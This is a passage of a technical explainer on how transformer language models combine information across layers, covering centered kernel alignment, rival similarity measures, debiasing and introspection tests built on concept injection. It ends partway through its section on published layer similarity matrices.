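# Locating where language models integrate information: layer similarity measures and verbal self-report tests

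## What does it mean for a language model to integrate information, and how could one find where it happens?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, from half a dozen in a small research model to 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. The text goes in as separate fragments, and the prediction often depends on several of them at once, so the model has to combine them along the way. Researchers want to know which layers do this. One common approach is to score how similar the layers are to one another and look for groups of similar layers. Whether such a group marks where the model integrates information depends on what "integrate" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different things.

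### One prompt through the layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Anthropic's study of its model Claude, includes an example we will use throughout. Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Reaching that answer requires the idea of a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

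The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m, the small model in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In GPT-3 the list has 12,288 entries, according to the primer in *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (2025), and tokens with similar meanings get similar lists.

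The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that a transformer keeps at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden representation, and most measurements in this field use activations.

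Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Each of its several parallel heads compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one. The head then adds a mixture of the positions' "value" vectors to the current position's residual stream, giving more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back to the residual stream.

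Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which shows how much depends on attention. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but at the end of the spider prompt it could only predict what usually follows "is".

The layers could plausibly produce the answer as follows. At the position of "webs", attention heads bring in information from the earlier words "animal" and "spins", and MLPs turn the combination into a representation of a spider. At the position of "is", heads in later layers bring in that representation, along with the information that the question is about a number of legs, and the layers after that turn the two into "8". Finally, the model multiplies the last vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

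This is a sketch, but part of it has direct support. Gurnee and colleagues read Claude's activations with the Jacobian lens (J-lens). For each layer and each vocabulary token, this method finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider".

### Pooling, synergy and a common format

In the plainest sense, integrating information means pooling it from several token positions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the word this way when it explains that attention lets a network "integrate information about previous words". *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also uses it this way. It finds that in one large model the early layers hardly build on each other's results from previous positions, and that integration across positions seems to start around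 layer 40. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) studies pooling through entropy, a measure of how much information a set of activations can carry. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the entropy at each layer rises as more text precedes the token and then levels off, and it levels off later in deeper layers. Deeper layers therefore seem to draw on longer context. Every layer has attention, though, so pooling can begin in the first layer, and locating it means finding which layers pool the most.

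Synergy is a stricter notion: information that several parts hold jointly and that no single part holds alone. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, give the example of depth vision, where neither eye alone supplies the three-dimensional structure that the two supply together. The mathematics comes from partial information decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend as a common standard. It splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts:

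I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Redundancy (Red) is the information about Y that either source provides on its own. Unique information is what only the first source (Un₁) or only the second (Un₂) provides, and synergy (Syn) is what the two provide only in combination. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and Y is whether they match. Seeing one coin gives no information about Y, but seeing both determines it, so the whole bit is synergy.

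In general, the split is not uniquely determined. The information in X₁ alone equals Red + Un₁, and the information in X₂ alone equals Red + Un₂. These bring the number of equations to three, but there are four unknowns. Researchers have to add a definition, commonly that Red is the smaller of the two single-source amounts. Other definitions exist, and Riedl and Rosas accept that none is best for every purpose.

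In the spider prompt, the model first pools three words with little gain in synergy. The word "webs" is almost enough to identify the spider, so "animal" and "spins" are mostly redundant. The last step, which combines "spider" and "legs", has more synergy. Over a set of questions that vary both the creature and the body part, the two words together determine the number, but neither does alone.

A third meaning of "integrate" is to put a result into a common format that many later computations can read, rather than just one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the Claude study for general readers, describes a test of this. The researchers asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time replaced the "France" direction in the activations with the one for "China". Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model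 kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should have changed at most one answer. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, Gurnee and colleagues got the expected answer in only 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

The idea of a common format comes from global workspace theory, an account of conscious thought that the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces the term to artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. In Baars's theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it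 enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a network of neurons that could do this. The theory gives weight to verbal report because the processors that produce speech also receive the broadcast, so people can put into words what the workspace contains, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The theory remains disputed as an account of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested it against a rival in 256 participants. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully supported, though workspace theorists have published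 their own reading of the data. A language model could still have a common format like this even if the theory is wrong about brains.

Studies often switch between these meanings. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe synergy as the mark of "genuine integration", then link the synergistic regions of the human brain to a global workspace, which is a claim about broadcasting. Riedl and Rosas object that "integration" was already ambiguous, because people use it both for systems whose parts all carry the same signal (redundancy) and for systems whose parts complement one another (synergy).

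The distinction matters because a model can do one of these things without another. To continue a text with a fixed line width, Claude has to track how many characters the current line contains, a total that depends on many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found no number words in the lens while Claude did this, and an edit that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked Claude for the count, number words appeared, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude had pooled the information in both cases, but it put the total into the common format only when asked for it.

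### What can count as evidence about a layer

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the usual measure of layer similarity, scores two layers from 0 to 1 by comparing the pairwise similarities each assigns to the same items. It does not directly measure which positions the information came from, what target the information is about, or whether any later computation uses it. When a run of consecutive layers scores as highly similar, forming what researchers call a block, the items keep roughly the same arrangement from one layer to the next. The model may have finished combining information and be holding the result ready for use, or those layers may just do very little. Gurnee and colleagues used a CKA block to help mark out the "workspace layers" of Claude. Inferring function from similarity in this way requires other kinds of evidence.

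One approach is decoding, in which the researcher tries to extract information from a layer's activations. This can be done by training a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations, or by using a lens that turns them into a ranked list of words. Decoding can show that a layer contains "spider", which no similarity score can do, but it cannot show that the model uses that information. Anthropic compares such a readout to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

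To test whether the content matters, researchers alter it and observe what changes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations, its answer for the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude works out the animal first and then the number of legs. If the edit had worked because the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8", the two replacements should have taken effect at the same depth.

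Decoding and intervention can give different results for the same content. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or spot an intruding sentence in another language. They then intervened to replace "Spanish" with "French". Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and spotted the intruding sentence. Whether a layer's content is in use therefore depends on the task.

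Interventions have weaknesses too. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a disabled component, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unused. A large effect may reflect only general disruption. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing the edit with a random change of the same size, but changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, and Ferrara argues for matching the damage instead.

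### Asking the model itself

If a model holds some content in a format that many of its computations can use, those that produce its verbal output should be able to use it too, so the model should be able to describe the content. In a verbal self-report test, an experimenter asks a model to describe its internal state and checks the answer against a state the experimenter has measured or set.

The check is necessary because a model's training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, and a model can imitate such descriptions regardless of what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that, for this reason, conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from invention. Even a true answer may be weak evidence of introspection, since a model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only have learned the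 phrase.

Lindsey therefore sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The influence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own earlier output does not qualify. The model must also register the state as its own before describing it. If an experimenter stimulates the units that make a model say "love" and then asks for its thoughts, the model may say that it is thinking about love only because the stimulation made that word more likely. Lindsey has no direct test of this last condition and relies on indirect evidence, such as asking whether the model notices any unexpected thought, a question that saying the injected word would not answer.

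Experimenters usually create the known state by concept injection, adding a vector that stands for a concept to the model's activations. To get a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. The experimenter knows which concept was injected, at which layer and how strongly, and can vary the layer to see at which depths the injection affects the model's report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also varies the token position, so the correct answer on each trial is the position of the injection, or "none" if there was no injection.

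Self-report tests also need sham trials, in which the experimenter injects nothing, because a model that always claims to notice something will be right on every injection trial. Ferrara tested eight open-weight models this way, and their answers distinguished real interventions from shams no better than chance. Yet in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the intervention's strength, a linear probe on the same activations detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A model's failure to report something is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing from its layers.

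## How does centered kernel alignment compare two layers?

Two layers can represent the same content with different numbers, so comparing their activations for the same prompt number by number can be misleading. The units of two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. Even within one network, shuffling a layer's units and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the function it computes unchanged. Layers of a single transformer are somewhat easier to compare because they all add to the same residual stream. But the model usually stores a concept as a direction spread over many entries, and a later layer may hold the same concept in a different direction. In a number-by-number comparison, that would look like a change of content.

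Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares items, such as prompts, instead of units. It checks whether the pairs of items that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. The same approach works for comparing two maps of the same towns, even if one map is upside down and has a different scale. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed the measure for neural networks.

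### From activations to a score

Four prompts are enough to show the calculation. Suppose they ask for the number of legs on an ant, the number of eyes on an ant, the number of legs on a spider and the number of eyes on a spider. Let x stand for the creature (−1 for ant, 1 for spider) and y for the body part (−1 for legs, 1 for eyes). Over the four prompts, in that order:

x = (−1, −1, 1, 1)
y = (−1, 1, −1, 1)

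If one layer holds only x and the next holds both x and y, the second layer has kept everything in the first and added y.

The calculation starts with a matrix of activations from each layer, with one row per item and one column per dimension. In this example, the first layer's matrix, X, has one column, and the second layer's matrix, Y, has two. The layers can have different widths, but the rows of both matrices must list the same items in the same order.

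Next, each layer gets a Gram matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of items. With the simplest kind of similarity, each entry is the dot product of two rows, so the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ:

```
 K: creature only         L: creature and body part
  1   1  -1  -1             2   0   0  -2
  1   1  -1  -1             0   2  -2   0
 -1  -1   1   1             0  -2   2   0
 -1  -1   1   1            -2   0   0   2
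```

In K, two prompts are similar if they share a creature. In L, two prompts that share only the creature or only the body part get 0, and prompts that share neither get −2. The tables can be compared because they are the same size, even though the layers have different widths.

The third step is centring, which subtracts the average activation from each row. Activations for different prompts often have a large part in common, which would otherwise make every pair of items look alike in every layer. One can instead centre the Gram matrix K directly by computing HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, n is the number of items, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. In the example, x and y already average zero, so centring changes nothing.

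The fourth step multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Here the sum is 16. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The symbol tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When similarity is measured with dot products, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between each dimension of one layer and each dimension of the other, so it is zero when no dimension of the first layer is linearly related to any dimension of the second.

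HSIC grows when the activations get larger, so the last step divides by the value each layer has with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

In the example, the sum of products is 16 for K with L, 16 for K with itself and 32 for L with itself, so the score is 16 / √(16 × 32), or 0.71. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as measuring the angle between the two Gram matrices. If each matrix is written as one long list of numbers, the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It is 1 when the matrices are proportional and 0 when the sum of their products is 0.

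With dot products there is also a shorter route to the same number, which skips the Gram matrices. If the columns of X and Y are centred, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix YᵀX compares dimensions with dimensions, while the Gram matrices compare items with items, but Kornblith and colleagues show that the sums come out equal. This form is handy when items far outnumber dimensions. One of their experiments used 75,804 tokens, for which a single Gram matrix would have about 5.7 billion entries.

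The formula is older than its use on neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues note that the linear version is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic that dates from 1976. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes the formula's other origin in machine learning, where Nello Cristianini and colleagues defined the alignment of two Gram matrices and Corinna Cortes and colleagues later added the centring.

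### Linear and RBF kernels

The function that turns two activations into a similarity is called a kernel. The dot product is the linear kernel. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends on the distance between two activations a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

With the RBF kernel, identical activations have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. When σ is small, only close neighbours count as similar, so the score depends mostly on local structure. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between items, so that scaling all the activations by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. They found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear kernel.

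For the study of integration, though, the linear and RBF kernels can give very different results. Suppose a third layer holds only whether x and y match, which over the four prompts is (1, −1, −1, 1). This is pure synergy, as with the two coins. The match has zero covariance with both x and y, so linear CKA between this layer and the one that holds x and y is 0. RBF CKA is 0.25 with σ at 0.8 times the median distance and 0.54 with σ at 0.4 times. Linear CKA can therefore be 0 even when one layer's content is a function of the other's. In a transformer the drop would rarely be so large, because x and y normally remain in the residual stream after a layer adds the match. If all three are present at equal strength, linear CKA with the earlier layer is 0.82.

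With an RBF kernel and unlimited data, an HSIC of zero implies that two layers are independent. But Kornblith and colleagues warn that HSIC does not estimate mutual information, which is how much information one layer provides about the other. They also think mutual information would be of little use here, because if a network's layers are all invertible, so that the input can be recovered exactly from any of them, every pair of layers has the same mutual information.

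### Which changes affect the score?

Rotating a layer's activations, reflecting them, or reordering the units does not change CKA, because the dot products and distances between items stay the same. CKA is also unchanged by uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same factor.

CKA does not change when activations are rotated, so a high score does not show that two layers share a format that the same later computations can read. A later layer reads the residual stream through fixed weights, which pick out fixed directions. If the model rotated its activations between two layers, their CKA would be 1, but weights that could read a concept from the first layer would generally fail on the second.

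Stretching a single direction does change the score. Suppose the second layer still holds x and y, but y is three times as large. The covariance between the layers is unchanged because y is unrelated to the first layer. But the second layer's HSIC with itself goes up by a factor of 41, so CKA falls from 0.71 to 0.11, even though x is unchanged and one can still read the creature perfectly from the second layer. In general, if y is s times as large as x, the score is 1/√(1 + s⁴). A direction with a large spread therefore quickly dominates the score, which can make CKA misleading in real models.

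When Kornblith and colleagues wrote, the main dispute was whether stretching should affect a similarity measure. Maithra Raghu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it should not. Multiplying a layer's output by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, leaves the network's overall behavior unchanged, so the two versions of the layer are arguably the same. An invertible matrix can stretch and skew as well as rotate, so a measure based on this argument would give the example a perfect score both times.

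Kornblith and colleagues gave two replies, the first of which is a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are items, and no item's activation is a linear combination of the others. Then some invertible linear map takes the items to any other arrangement that meets this condition. A measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps must therefore give all these arrangements the same score. Under this condition, two layers with 4,096 dimensions, measured on 1,000 prompts, would look identical regardless of what they contained. This is a serious problem for language models, whose layers often have thousands of dimensions.

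They also reply that the sizes of directions carry information. A network trained by gradient descent, the usual procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what it learns. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large directions. Distances between activations depend mostly on those directions and are useful in practice. A measure that ignores size can't distinguish networks that agree in their main directions from networks that agree only in their smallest ones.

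To test this, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which are wholly or partly unaffected by stretching.

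The evidence is much less one-sided for transformers than for the convolutional image networks that produced the 99.3% result. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten small English-to-German translation models and found that every measure did reasonably well, though the results depended on where in each layer they took the activations. On activations taken right after a layer adds its output to the residual stream, linear CKA found the matching layer 73.6% of the time, while one version of CCA reached 95.2% and RBF CKA reached 98.1% with a well-chosen bandwidth. The test used far more tokens than dimensions, so the theorem did not apply.

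In a sense, Raghu's side also has the better argument for present purposes. If the question is whether information about the creature is still available to later layers, in the example it is both times, but CKA doesn't show this. CKA measures whether the items keep the same overall arrangement, giving the most weight to the directions in which they vary most. Kornblith and colleagues call similarity between representations an ill-defined problem because it isn't clear which aspects an index should focus on.

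### The rival measures

The other common measures differ mainly in which changes do not affect their scores. The table shows five of them applied to the example, first with y at its original size and then with y tripled.

| Measure | Leaves the score unchanged | Original y | Tripled y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Representational similarity analysis (rank correlation of distances) | Anything that keeps the order of the distances | 0.50 | 0.00 |
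| CCA (mean correlation) | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (squared, layers scaled to equal size; 0 means identical) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.59 | 1.37 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (one neighbour) | Anything that keeps each item's nearest neighbour | tie | 0 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), from neuroscience, is the closest relative of CKA. Like CKA, it builds a table of similarities or distances between items for each representation and compares the tables. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a choice of two functions, an inner one that compares two items and an outer one that compares the tables. In the original proposal, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the outer function is Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries. Other variants are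 closer to CKA, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* treats a centred form of RSA as equivalent to it. If the inner function is a correlation across units, rotating the activations can change the result.

In practice, RSA and CKA often agree. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applied both to the same brain scans and found that their scores for different brain regions correlated at 0.91. But CKA gave higher scores to one region involved in recognising objects and lower scores to early visual areas. The study attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

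CCA finds a pair of directions, one in each layer, along which the items' positions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs. In the example it finds x in both layers and gives a correlation of 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that one version of CCA and linear CKA have almost the same formula. Both add up the squared overlaps between the principal directions of the two layers, but CKA weights each overlap by how much the items vary along those directions, while CCA weights them all equally. In CCA, directions along which the items barely vary, which may be noise, therefore count as much as those along which they vary most.

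Two variants are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest directions, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. This makes the score steadier, but it can change abruptly when a direction crosses the cutoff. In the example, SVCCA still gives 1 when y is three times as large. If y were ten times as large, x would account for just under 1% of the variance, so SVCCA would discard it and the score would drop to 0. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites benchmarks in which PWCCA performed best of the CCA family.

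Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers' items remain after one layer is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) gives its range as 0 to 2. It ignores the same changes as CKA but is less affected by large directions, because CKA in effect squares their sizes. CKA can therefore miss the loss of a smaller direction. If the second layer holds x and a tripled y, and a later layer deletes x, the CKA between those two layers is still 0.99. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) offers this lack of sensitivity to moderate differences as one reason why CKA did poorly at tracking how well networks handle unfamiliar data. It tested whether several measures registered changes that affect what a network can do and ignored those that come from random starting weights. Procrustes distance performed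 consistently well.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores global structure. For each item, it lists the k closest items in each layer and counts how many appear on both lists. In the first layer, the nearest neighbour of the question about an ant's legs is the one about an ant's eyes. With y tripled, it is the one about a spider's legs, so the overlap is 0. Distances beyond the neighbourhood have no effect, so a few very large distances can't distort the score, but the score depends on k and on which items are in the sample. For these reasons, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) used it only as a check on CKA. A hybrid called CKNNA, whose formula appears in *RL's Razor* (2025), computes CKA using only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both layers. It becomes ordinary CKA when k is large enough to include every pair.

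All the measures in the table, as usually applied, give one number for a pair of layers, so they can't show that the second layer contains the first layer's information but not the reverse. Information imbalance gives a separate number for each direction, which is useful for a model that adds information layer by layer. It measures how each item's nearest neighbour in layer A ranks by distance from that item in layer B. The result is near 0 if the neighbours stay close and near 1 if they are scattered at random. Mahaut and Baroni (2026) used it on image models in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. In late layers, one model predicted the neighbourhoods of others better than they predicted its own, which Mahaut and Baroni take as a sign that it held more information there.

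### Too few items

CKA wrongly gives high scores to unrelated layers when dimensions outnumber items. The diagonal of each layer's Gram matrix compares every item with itself, so those entries are large in any layer. The entries off the diagonal are small by comparison, because two random activations in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Both Gram matrices therefore have the same pattern of large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere, which gives the layers a high CKA score.

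*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have P dimensions and n items, it simplifies to P / (P + n + 1). At the width of GPT-3's layers, 12,288 dimensions, two such matrices would score about 0.92 with 1,000 items and 0.11 with 100,000. The formula assumes that all dimensions vary equally and independently. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. It also differs from layer to layer, which could partly account for a pattern in the scores.

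Murphy and colleagues show how this can mislead in practice. They compared layers of image networks with brain scans from people who had looked at the same 720 images. Standard CKA scored the correctly matched data only slightly higher than data with the images shuffled, so most of the score did not depend on what the people saw.

The remedy is a debiased estimator, based on a correction to HSIC by Le Song and colleagues. It sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and then centres what remains with slightly different divisors. For two different items i and j, the new entry is

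Ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where aᵢⱼ is the old entry, rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of rows i and j, and t is the sum of the whole table. The rest of the calculation is as before: multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and normalise. On the brain data, the debiased score was zero for shuffled and for random data, and positive only where the matching was real. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared text with images. Adding random noise to the text representations raised the standard score but not the debiased one.

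Debiased CKA can fall as low as −1, so the usual description of CKA as a score from 0 to 1 applies only to the standard version. It also needs a reasonable number of items to give a useful score. The four prompts are too few, and on them it gives 0.50 with the original y and −0.41 with y tripled. With 250 copies of each prompt, it gives 0.71 and 0.11, the same as the standard formula.

Debiasing corrects for having too few items, but not for measuring only some of the dimensions. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the debiased score is too low when dimensions are missing. If a representation varies along 300 equally important directions and a researcher records two samples of 200 units from it, the paper's formula gives an expected score of about 0.40, even though the true match is perfect.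 This mainly affects neuroscientists, who can record only a fraction of the cells in a brain region. Researchers can read every dimension of a language model's layers, so the problem arises only if they drop some to save computation.

Even an unbiased CKA score should be compared with a baseline. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared pairs of different language models and found a mean CKA of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for models with random weights. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. Some of it may also be finite-sample bias, since they used the standard formula with at most 800 problems, and their models have well over 1,000 dimensions per layer. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that reporting the best match among many layers also inflates the result, because the best score rises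 by chance as more layers are compared. It corrects for this and for width by comparing each score with those expected from unrelated data. After the correction, most of the reported global similarity between different models disappeared, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remained.

### Building a layer similarity matrix

To compare all the layers of a model, a researcher runs one set of items through it, saves the activations at every layer, and computes CKA for every pair of layers. A model with 96 layers has 4,560 distinct pairs. The scores go into a grid with the layers in order along both sides. With standard or debiased CKA, the diagonal is 1, because each layer matches itself, and the grid is symmetric. If brighter colors show higher scores, a group of consecutive, similar layers appears as a bright square along the diagonal.

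CKA measures only how a layer arranges the items it is given, so the first choice is which items to use. Prompts that differ only in their creature can't show what the layer does with body parts. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) built CKA matrices for six pairs of models, each pair a base model and a version trained to reason. They used the matrices to find the range of layers whose place in the model's overall organisation had changed most, starting with 87 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. When they used problems from the 2024 edition of the AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the new range overlapped the original one in only two of the six pairs, and with the 2025 edition it overlapped the original in none.

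A prompt gives one activation per token, so we also have to choose how to turn these activations into rows of a matrix. Usama and Chang take the last token of each prompt, which can attend to everything before it. This keeps the items separate, but if every prompt ends in the same token, the embeddings at that position are identical and there is no variation to compare. That is probably why they report a score of 0.000 at the embedding layer. Lee and colleagues instead stack the activations from all the tokens, treating each token as an item. This gives many more rows, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective number of items is smaller than the number of rows. It also changes what the score measures, since two tokens can be similar because they are the same word or appear in similar positions.

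The third way is to average over tokens, and the result depends on which tokens are used. Wang and colleagues gave a language model 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine the scenes, and used debiased CKA to compare its final layer with an image model's representations of the pictures. Averaging over the 128 tokens the model wrote gave a score of 0.41, against 0.29 for the best single token among them. Averaging over the prompt gave 0.18. Early tokens in a prompt can't draw on later ones, so the average includes positions where the model has not yet seen most of the caption. Middle layers matched the images best when prompt tokens were used, but not when generated ones were, so someone looking for the layers with the richest content could get different answers from the same model.

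Researchers also have to pick a point within each layer. Lee and colleagues sample 11 points across the attention and MLP computations. Kornblith and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in translation models when they compared attention and MLP outputs before the model added them to the residual stream. Attention outputs resembled other attention outputs, and MLP outputs resembled other MLP outputs. The residual stream after each layer is the natural choice for finding blocks of consecutive layers, since it holds the accumulated sum that later layers take as input. The rows can also be vectors other than activations, such as the J-lens directions of each layer, to which Gurnee and colleagues applied CKA in the Claude study.

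A matrix of CKA scores should be compared with a baseline. Murphy and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with the items shuffled in one of the two representations, and again with random data. A copy of the model with random weights shows how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. A published matrix is hard to interpret without the number of items, the width of the layers and the version of CKA, since a score of 0.9 may reflect close agreement or may result almost entirely from using too few prompts.

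## What do layer similarity matrices of language models look like?

In most published examples, the layers of a language model form a few groups of adjacent, similar layers: a short group near the input, a long one in the middle and sometimes a short one near the output. The reported boundaries between these groups differ across studies, and some matrices have no sharp boundaries.

Researchers first described the pattern in image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed linear CKA between all the layers of image classifiers that differed in depth and width. In the larger networks, a long run of mostly later layers were highly similar to each other and formed a bright square in the matrix, which they named "block structure". Smaller networks had no block but developed one when trained on less data, so the block depended on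 a network's capacity relative to its training set. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied. It nearly vanished when they removed the direction along which each layer's activations varied most, an early sign that a block may reflect very little of what its layers contain.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found blocks of similar layers in language models. They further trained three models that classify text, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on twelve language tasks, then compared layers at the classifier token, a special position from which the model produces its answer. Before this fine-tuning, the similarity between ALBERT's layers fell gradually with distance. After fine-tuning on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, its 24 layers split into two blocks, roughly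 the first 10 and the last 14. The early block still resembled the original model, but the late block resembled none of the original layers. ALBERT and RoBERTa split this way on nearly every task, but ELECTRA mostly did not.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so the boundary after layer 10 cannot come from a change of weights. It marks a change in how the activations are arranged. A layer similarity matrix compares activations, so two layers in different blocks may still perform the same operation.

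### Reading a matrix

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) has a matrix small enough to read entry by entry. It comes from a language model that passes text through an initial stage and then six times through a recurrent one, and it compares the activations after each of these seven steps. The first two steps are almost identical, with a CKA of 0.996. They score only about 0.33 to 0.65 with the later steps, which all score at least 0.907 with one another. In simplified form, the matrix looks like this:

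```
 1.00  1.00  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50
 1.00  1.00  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50
 0.50  0.50  1.00  0.95  0.95  0.95  0.95
 0.50  0.50  0.95  1.00  0.95  0.95  0.95
 0.50  0.50  0.95  0.95  1.00  0.95  0.95
 0.50  0.50  0.95  0.95  0.95  1.00  0.95
 0.50  0.50  0.95  0.95  0.95  0.95  1.00
```

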